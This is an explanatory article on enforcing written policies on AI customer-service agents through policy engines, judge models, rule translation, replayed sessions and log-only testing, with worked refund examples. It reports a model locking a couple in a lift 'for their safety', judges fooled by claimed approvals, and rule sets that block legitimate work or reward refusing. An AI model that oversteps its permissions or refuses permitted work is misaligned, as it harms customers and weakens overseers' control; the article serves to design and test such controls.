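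He and colleagues then tested whether telling judges how to read a rule would help. They took the five most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations, and borrowed 12 methods of interpretation from American law. One tells the judge to read the rule narrowly and keep to its wording, and another to read it broadly in light of its purpose. The researchers measured disagreement as entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

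Here *p* is the share of judges that give a particular verdict, and the sum covers all possible verdicts. If all five agree, *H* is 0. With logarithms to base 2, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. For all five rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no instructions on interpretation. Some methods helped with one rule but not another. Rewriting the rules also made the verdicts more consistent.

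Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and choosing how to read a rule is a policy decision. Without instructions, the five judges tended to read rules broadly, which may not be what a company wants. An example from He and colleagues illustrates the danger. They asked GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. When told of a deadly virus outside, the model locked a couple in the lift for their own safety.

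The rules in both studies are much vaguer than a refund limit, so these numbers don't predict how often judges would disagree about the shop's policy. But they suggest that the shop could easily find unclear rules by giving the same cases to two different models. It could then reword any rule that the models often interpret differently. It should repeat this whenever it replaces its judge, because a new model may interpret the same policy differently.

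### Why no guard is perfect for every policy

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves a limit on what any such check can achieve. It defines a guard as a program that reads a model's output and blocks it or lets it pass. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The paper proves that if the model can produce every finite text, a perfect guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can work out, for every possible text, whether the policy forbids it. The same limit applies to a judge model because it is also a program.

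A ban on certain phrases is decidable because a program can search for them. But if a policy forbids any program that would delete the customer database, no algorithm can correctly judge every program against it. Suppose a new program runs another program that never touches the database, and then deletes the database. The new program breaks the policy only if the other one finishes. An algorithm that could always detect violations could therefore tell whether any program will eventually finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

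For an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many texts. If a guard were wrong about only a finite number, a list of corrections would make it perfect. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts. So no vendor can truthfully promise to perfectly enforce whatever policy a customer writes.

The proof does not show how often a guard will be wrong in practice, because the errors could all be on texts that no agent ever produces. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use, there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted outputs as rarely as anyone likes. It has a long but finite list of permitted texts and blocks everything else, but no general method can compile that list for an undecidable policy. Real models also have a maximum output length, which leaves a finite number of possible outputs,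 so a perfect guard exists in principle for each model. Claude Code's judge missed 17% of overreach mostly because it misjudged what users had agreed to, rather than because of undecidability.

The paper is more useful for deciding where to put a check. An engine can perfectly enforce a list of forbidden actions if it can inspect and block every action. For example, it can refuse every call to delete_customer. But if the agent has a tool that runs any script, the engine can inspect only the script and would have to predict what it will do. The shop would do better to run scripts from an account without permission to delete customers, so that the database refuses any attempt.

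### Dividing a policy between an engine and a judge

A rule belongs in the policy engine if the tool call and the recorded events contain everything needed to decide every case. If the decision depends on what somebody wrote or meant, the rule needs a judge. If a rule needs both, the engine should set an outer limit that the judge cannot relax. OpenAI's guide recommends a similar division for moderating content, with fixed rules for clear cases and the model only for ambiguous ones.

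Here is how that works for five rules the shop might have:

| Rule | Policy engine | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| No refund if the customer first asked more than 90 days after delivery | compares the dates | not needed |
| A refund of $500 to $1,000 needs a manager's approval | requires a recorded approval for that order and amount | not needed |
| No refund for goods that the customer reports as faulty | cannot decide | looks for a report of a fault in the customer's messages |
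| Goodwill credit must be in proportion to the trouble caused | refuses any credit above $20 | compares the amount with the complaint |
| Suppliers may receive only the customer details they need for delivery | allows email only to listed suppliers | looks for other details in the message |

Managers often give approval in conversation, which may make the second rule seem suited to a judge. However, the judge may take a user's word that a manager approved, as in Google's marketing example.

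The third rule caused trouble earlier because the engine would have relied on the agent to state the reason for a refund. A model judge can recognise "my kettle has given up" as a report of a fault. If it misses a fault report, the shop pays a $60 refund that the guarantee team should have handled, a mistake it can afford.

Two judges are most likely to disagree about goodwill credit. If a parcel arrives a day late and the agent proposes $15, one might find that fair and another generous. The engine's limit means a bad verdict costs at most $20, but the shop's accounts system would have to stop an agent from giving the same customer several credits in different sessions. A couple of examples in the policy, such as $5 for a day's delay, would make the verdicts more predictable.

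With the supplier rule, even if the judge wrongly allows a message, the engine ensures that it goes only to a company the shop already deals with. If the judge wrongly blocks a message, a delivery may be late, so someone in the warehouse needs to see the refusal.

In all five cases, an action should go ahead only if nothing blocks it. The judge can then stop a refund that the engine would allow, but can't approve one that the engine has blocked. Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy that nobody can enforce perfectly should state which errors are acceptable, how often, and who reviews them. For goodwill credit, the shop might accept one poor verdict in 20 and have customer service read a sample every week.

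## Checking, testing and revising the rules

A formal rule can be valid code and still make an agent useless. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found an example when they translated the retail policy from a widely used test of customer service agents. The policy tells the agent to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation. A language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer. The agent authenticates customers by looking them up, and the rule blocked the two tools that do this, so the agent could never have helped anyone.

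The model made other mistakes with the test's airline policy. It required the customer's confirmation before the agent could use any of eight tools that only look things up or do calculations, so customers would have had to approve a check on their flight's status. It attached a condition about travel insurance to the tool that changes flights, but that tool lacks the argument the condition needs. It also required authentication, although the airline agent has no tool for that.

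### Catching defects before a rule runs

NOMOS is a translator built by the company Corners, which has not released the software. It works in four passes. In the first, ordinary software splits the policy into clauses. In the second, a language model proposes rules for each clause, choosing conditions from a fixed list that a person prepared, such as "the cabin is basic economy". The model does this five times because its answers vary. In the third pass, ordinary software checks every proposed rule and repairs or rejects the defective ones. After a vote among the five runs, the last pass writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from, along with a record of every repair and rejection.

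The third pass needs only the tool schema and two tables that come with the list of conditions. One table gives the tools that can satisfy each condition, and the other gives the arguments that each condition reads. This is enough to find five kinds of defect:

| Defect | Airline | Retail | What NOMOS does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks a tool that its own condition depends on | 0 | 4 | frees that tool |
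| The rule demands confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 | limits the rule to tools that change something |
| The condition reads an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 | removes the tool, and rejects the rule if no tool is left |
| No tool can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 | rejects the rule |
| The rule covers all tools and the software cannot narrow it | 11 | 2 | rejects the rule |
| Total | 29 of 79 (36.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) | |

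Only 10 of the 79 proposed airline rules and 5 of the 53 retail rules came into use. Most of the rest were duplicates, because the five runs largely proposed the same rules. NOMOS merged 42 duplicates for the airline and 45 for retail. It rejected 24 airline rules and 2 retail rules as defective, and dropped 3 more airline rules and 1 more retail rule because too few runs had proposed them. It repaired the other defective rules, five in each domain, and these went on to the vote.

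Yu and colleagues also tried a fresh set of proposals without any of the checks. Of the resulting rules, 8 of 14 for the airline and 3 of 5 for retail could never have worked. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, including a rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools.

The checks for blocked tools cover one rule at a time, so they can miss a deadlock between two rules. Suppose the shop has one rule that blocks lookup_order until a manager approves the refund, and another that blocks requests for approval until the agent has looked up the order. Together, these rules stop every refund, even though each is fine alone. The checks also can't find a rule that the model never proposed. NOMOS proposed rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy.

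### Replaying recorded sessions

Some rules run without error but forbid the wrong thing. While developing NOMOS, Yu and colleagues translated a telecom company's policy, which tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule forbade payment requests when a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule named a real tool and a condition the software could check, so it got through the third pass.

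Yu and colleagues found the error by running the new rules over recorded sessions of an agent that had worked without them. They counted how many calls the rules would have refused in sessions where the agent completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, or 95.9%. The same condition also restricted the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The rule was therefore wrong for payment requests but apparently right for restoring lines, and deleting it altogether would have removed a useful restriction.

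NOMOS flags a rule if it refuses at least 90% of calls to a particular tool. It flagged none of the final airline or retail rules, but some came close. The airline rules would have refused 5 of the 6 bookings and 31 of the 43 flight changes in successful sessions. Most of these refusals happened because NOMOS lets each confirmation cover only one change, whereas the recorded agent often made two changes after a single "yes". Someone has to decide whether the airline wants to allow this. A high refusal rate is a good reason to examine a rule, but it doesn't prove that the rule is wrong, because an agent can break the policy and still complete the task.

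Apollo Research also recommends replaying failed sessions. With Watcher, a company can test whether a proposed change to its monitors would have caught last month's failures, and sessions that the monitors flag become test cases for later changes. A rule that blocks nothing in successful sessions may also block nothing in failed ones, so an organisation should replay both.

### Fewer violations, and how much work gets done

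Yu and colleagues then ran agents with the rules in force. Most of the runs used Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small model that a company can run on its own machines. They counted violations against a separate set of hand-written rules, because checking against the rules that NOMOS enforced would have found very few.

| | Airline, no rules | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no rules | Retail, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
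| Calls that changed something | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violations | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Calls without a violation | 119 | 113 | 423 | 542 |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The airline agent made only a third as many changes with the rules in force as without them, and NOMOS refused 226 attempts. But the number of changes that followed the policy hardly fell, from 119 to 113, and in retail it rose. The lower violation rate therefore isn't mainly due to the agent doing less, which is always one way to lower it.

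The rise in completed airline tasks is less impressive than it looks. It could be due to chance when the agent attempted each task once, although it was statistically significant when the agent had to complete the same task two, three or four times. More importantly, an agent can score well on this test by refusing requests. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) classes 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones where the agent should turn the customer down, so an agent that refused everything might complete nearly half of them. When Yu and colleagues repeated the airline test with another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the rules raised its success rate from 22.8% to 46.8%, but it made only 28 changes in 250 sessions.

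Retail is a better test of whether the agent can still do its job, because only 7 of the 114 tasks call for a refusal. The success rate fell slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance. The share of tasks that ended without a violation rose by 6.8 points, or by only 0.7 points if one confirmation is allowed to cover several changes. On this evidence, the retail rules prevented many violations with little or no loss of completed work.

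Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two clauses that NOMOS had no rule for. One limits where a refund can go, and the other concerns exchanging an item for the same item. The hand-written rules had also missed these clauses at first. Once Yu and colleagues added them, the measured violation rate with NOMOS rose from 3.3% to 6.9%.

Checking against the hand-written rules also missed some false blocks. The airline's policy bars basic economy customers from changing flights but lets them change cabin. One tool makes both kinds of change, and NOMOS blocked it for every basic economy booking. In replayed successful sessions, all 15 calls this rule refused were attempts to change only the cabin. Yu and colleagues count four of the refusals as definite mistakes. A model judge objected to the other 11 for reasons unrelated to the rule. The hand-written rules contained the same error,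 so they matched all 228 airline refusals checked against them.

In another session, a customer approved a booking, but the first attempt failed because of a formatting error. The agent tried again, and NOMOS blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the approval. The agent then told the customer that a system restriction prevented the booking and transferred them to a person. Yu and colleagues defend the block, arguing that a second attempt may differ from what the customer approved. That is a fair concern, but a rule could compare the two attempts and allow an identical retry.

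### The same policy with a judge

PolicyGuard leaves the decision to a judge model. Before each tool call that would change something, the judge reads the conversation, the policy, and a checklist that another model wrote for that tool. It marks each requirement as met or not met. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent feedback on what is missing, such as the customer's answer to a question about insurance. Kang and colleagues count 29 of the airline policy's 43 requirements as depending on the conversation or an earlier lookup, so a program given only the call's arguments can't check them.

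With the judge, GPT-5.4 completed 58% of airline tasks in all four attempts, up from 46%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 78%, up from 72%. Kang and colleagues also tested ToolGuard, which translates the policy into program code. It reduced Sonnet's score to 58%, mainly because it blocked too many legitimate changes. Fixed rules can therefore do more harm than good, especially with an agent that already follows the policy fairly well.

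Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard to compare with NOMOS. The two completed about the same share of tasks, but the average session took 74% longer with PolicyGuard's judge (37.1 seconds) than with NOMOS (21.3 seconds). In their own tests, Kang and colleagues found that the judge increased the time by 40% to 66% compared with having no judge, depending on the model. A smaller judge added less than half a second to a 32-second task, but GPT-5.4 then completed only 52% of tasks in all four attempts. That may be a reasonable trade when a customer is chatting with an agent, but it depends on the small model. When Yu and colleagues used a local model as the judge, the agent completed 16% of tasks in all five attempts, half as many as with NOMOS.

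Turning a policy into a checklist can also introduce mistakes. Kang and colleagues compared their checklist with the policy by hand and found that it stated 34 of the 43 requirements exactly and 8 partly, and omitted 1. It also gave some customers three free bags where the policy gives four. The judge could also be too literal. It once blocked a change because the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" instead of just "yes".

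### Putting the rules into force

The shop's compliance officer and engineer should begin by reading each formal rule next to the sentence it came from. They need to do this together because each may miss what the other knows. At the airline, a compliance officer would have known that basic economy customers can change cabin, but only an engineer would have known that the same tool changes flights. They should check that the numbers and the list of tools match, and that the rule permits what the sentence permits. Then they should go through the plain-language document, mark every sentence that has no formal rule, and note what enforces it instead.

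The next step is to test cases close to the limits, where mistakes are most likely. The officer should write down the expected answers before anyone runs the tests, because it is easy to see a result and decide it was what one wanted. The shop's rules allow refunds below $500 per order if the customer first asked within 90 days of delivery, and require a manager's approval from $500 to $1,000.

| Test | Expected result |
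|---|---|
| $499.99, customer first asked on day 90 | allowed |
| $500, first asked on day 30, no approval | refused |
| $500, first asked on day 30, manager approved this refund | allowed |
| $80, first asked on day 91 | refused |
| $80, first asked on day 88, agent reads the message on day 91 | allowed |
| Two refunds of $400 on the same order, no approval | first allowed, second refused |
| The same two refunds, sent at the same moment | only one allowed |
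| lookup_order at the start of a conversation | allowed |

The last test would reveal a deadlock like the one in the retail rules. The test before it covers simultaneous calls, which could also have let transfers exceed the bank's cap. A rule that is correct when calls arrive in sequence can fail when they overlap (InfoQ, 2026).

A test can fail even when the rule is right. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, which concerns a product that checks text, distinguishes mistakes in the rules from mistakes in turning the text into facts the rules can use. The shop can make the same distinction. If the engine refuses the customer who asked on day 88, the rule may be counting to the wrong date, or the support system may have supplied the wrong date. If the engineer makes the test pass by extending the limit to 93 days, the fault will remain and other customers will get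 refunds they shouldn't.

### Log-only mode

The shop can then try the rules on real requests without enforcing them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a policy engine that evaluates each log-only rule on every request and records the result, but uses only the active rules to decide what happens. For each log-only rule, AWS counts how often it matched a request and how often enforcing it would have changed the decision. AWS treats the second count as the main sign of whether a rule is ready. If that count stays at zero, enforcing the rule won't block any current traffic.

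However, a count of zero isn't always good. The shop gets about 20 refund requests a day that are too late or too large. If the agent has been trying to pay them all, new limits should change about 280 decisions in two weeks. If no decisions change, the rules may not be working, or the agent may already refuse such requests because of its instructions. If 2,000 change, the rules may be blocking ordinary refunds. The officer should therefore estimate the number beforehand and read a sample of the affected requests.

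AWS tests each log-only rule against the active rules but not against other log-only rules. If the shop adds two rules that cause trouble only together, their separate results may look fine. The shop can test a new set of rules together by putting the entire engine into log-only mode, but then the engine enforces nothing. The two settings have the same name, so someone testing one rule could turn off enforcement of every rule by mistake.

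A log-only rule also prevents no harm while it is on trial. Two weeks of observing a refund limit might cost the shop some money. But it makes more sense to enforce a ban on deleting customer records at once and deal with any false blocks as they come up.

When the results look right, the engineer activates the rule, and it takes effect within a few seconds. The officer then reviews refusals, perhaps every day in the first week and a sample after that. It helps to sort them by rule. In the airline test, the requirement for confirmation caused 61% of NOMOS's refusals, so a mistake in that rule would have mattered more than mistakes in most of the others combined. The officer should also read some of the actions that the engine allowed, because a policy sentence that was never turned into a rule produces no refusals.

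Each rule needs an owner who can change it and who is told when it blocks something it should allow. For the refund limits, this could be the head of customer service, who would consult finance about any increase. The engineer shouldn't be the owner just because they know how to edit the rule. If a clerk reports that the agent refused a valid refund, the engineer can find out why, but someone responsible for refunds has to decide whether to change the limit.

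### One requirement at a bank

In June 2026 Microsoft released two open-source tools for testing and enforcing policies. *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes the first, Adaptive Spec-driven Scoring for Evaluation and Regression Testing (ASSERT). ASSERT uses a model to expand a written requirement into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which an expert can edit. It then generates test conversations that vary details such as the type of request, the customer and the available tools. It runs the real agent on them, records every tool call, and has a judge model score each recording against the list. The second tool, Agent Control Specification (ACS), provides a standard way to add controls to a running agent. According to Microsoft, ACS decides whether to allow an action and the agent's host software enforces the decision.

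Microsoft demonstrates both on a bank's support agent. The bank requires verified authorisation before the agent reads or changes the records of customers in a sensitive risk tier. The agent had a correct, well-tested check for deposit accounts, but the services the bank added later for loans, brokerage accounts and client records never used it. Testing the check alone would not have revealed this gap. ASSERT found it by starting from the requirement, which mentions no particular kind of account, so its test conversations covered all four services.

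The agent did something forbidden on 8% of 72 test prompts. Firmer instructions reduced this to 6%, a difference of only one or two cases. The engineers then wrote one ACS rule that checks the risk tier on any record from any service. This reduced violations to zero without interfering with legitimate requests.

The published rule has two weaknesses that could let the same problem return. It applies only to tools on a list, and it treats a record with no risk tier as standard. Suppose the bank adds mortgages. If nobody puts the mortgage tool on the list, or if the new service leaves out the tier, the agent can read a sensitive customer's mortgage without authorisation. Treating a missing tier as sensitive would be safer, but this would cause false blocks until every service supplied a tier.

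ASSERT also found a failure that no such rule could fix. Some customers claimed an authority they had not proved, and their requests otherwise looked like legitimate ones. A rule had no field to check, so the engineers used a classifier, a model that sorts requests into allowed and forbidden. They compared it with stricter instructions on 120 new cases. Both stopped all the forbidden behaviour, so a test that counted only violations would have rated them equally. But the agent mishandled 47% of the permitted cases with the stricter instructions and 27% with the classifier. It also mishandled 27% with neither, so the classifier did not raise the error rate, but the agent was already failing many customers who had done nothing wrong.

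These figures come from a demonstration agent and generated test cases, so they illustrate the method more than they predict its performance at a real bank. The scores also depend on the judge model. In Microsoft's checks, judge models typically agreed with human reviewers 80% to 90% of the time, compared with about 90% agreement among the reviewers themselves. Microsoft warns that vague requirements still produce vague tests, and that passing them does not certify compliance. It also advises keeping the test cases fixed while comparing controls, because a better score on new cases may only mean that they were easier.

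### How policies decay

A policy can stop working even if nobody edits it, because the agent, its tools and the business all change. Four problems are especially likely:

| Problem | Signs | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| New tools | A tool that no restriction mentions, or calls that shift from a restricted tool to a new one | Compare the rules with the tool schema at every release and run the tests again |
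| Too many exceptions | Exceptions for single customers or past events, with no recorded reason | Give each exception an end date, and replace similar ones with a general rule |
| Conflicting rules | An action that one rule permits but the engine always refuses | Decide which rule should win and rewrite the other |
| Controls switched off | Refusals that drop suddenly while traffic does not, or an engine left in log-only mode | Suspend only the rule that causes trouble, and set a date for fixing it |

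Default deny gives less protection against new tools than it seems to. The engine blocks a new tool until someone writes a permit for it, but an engineer who wants the agent to use the tool will soon do so. The issue_store_credit tool could get round the shop's 90-day limit this way. Whoever permits a new tool should therefore go through the existing restrictions and record which apply to it.

People usually have good reasons for adding exceptions. The shop might allow late refunds for a region cut off by a storm, then for Christmas presents, then for customers of a supplier that went bankrupt. A policy engine can apply all of these correctly, but after two years nobody may be able to tell which ones still matter. With a judge model, the extra conditions can also cause errors. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested models on policies supplied in the prompt and found that nearly all of them did worse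 when the policies included exceptions and conditions. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 23.6% when it applied a whole policy and 52.4% when it considered each rule separately. A company that uses a small judge could therefore give it one rule at a time, though this requires more model calls.

*VEPA* defines two rules as conflicting if they give opposite answers on at least one possible action. Cedar always resolves such conflicts in favour of the prohibition, without crashing or warning anyone. For example, if a manufacturer recalls a heater and the shop adds a rule that permits refunds for it at any time, the ban on refunds after 90 days still applies, and customers who bought the heater more than 90 days ago can't get one. In log-only mode, the new rule would match their requests but never change a decision, and the shop could easily mistake this for a sign that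 the rule was safe to enforce. The shop has to put the exception into the ban itself, so that it prohibits late refunds except for recalled goods.

VEPA also revises its own rules. After people mark some of its past decisions as right or wrong, a language model proposes edits. It can add, delete or rewrite a rule, split a broad rule into narrower ones, or merge overlapping rules. Ordinary software rejects any version that contains a conflict. From the remaining versions, the system looks for one that corrects recent mistakes without reversing decisions that were right. It applies a new rule only after the rule has matched enough marked cases, and suspends the rule if later cases contradict it.

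On a mixed stream of safety and security cases, VEPA reached an F1 score of about 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the best system that kept its lessons as ordinary text. Removing the software that rejects faulty versions lowered the score by 0.13, more than removing any other part tested. Letting new rules take effect immediately lowered it by only 0.03. This supports checking every edit against the whole set of rules, even a small edit by a careful person. But the system learns whatever its reviewers teach it. If the shop's clerks marked late refunds to regular customers as correct, VEPA could gradually introduce the loyalty exception that the managing director had rejected. The shop could use such a system to suggest edits, as long as the owner of each rule approved them.

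False blocks are the most likely reason for staff to switch a control off. A clerk who has to override the agent 15 times a day will look for another way to work, and a manager under pressure may ask the engineer to disable the engine temporarily. Apollo Research offers a product that shows customers which policies are creating friction, and a shop without one can get much of the same information by counting the refusals that staff later reverse. AWS lets an engineer move a single rule back to log-only mode while the others stay in force. If the 90-day rule starts blocking valid refunds on the first day of the January sales, the shop can suspend that rule until the date is fixed and still prevent the agent from deleting a customer record.
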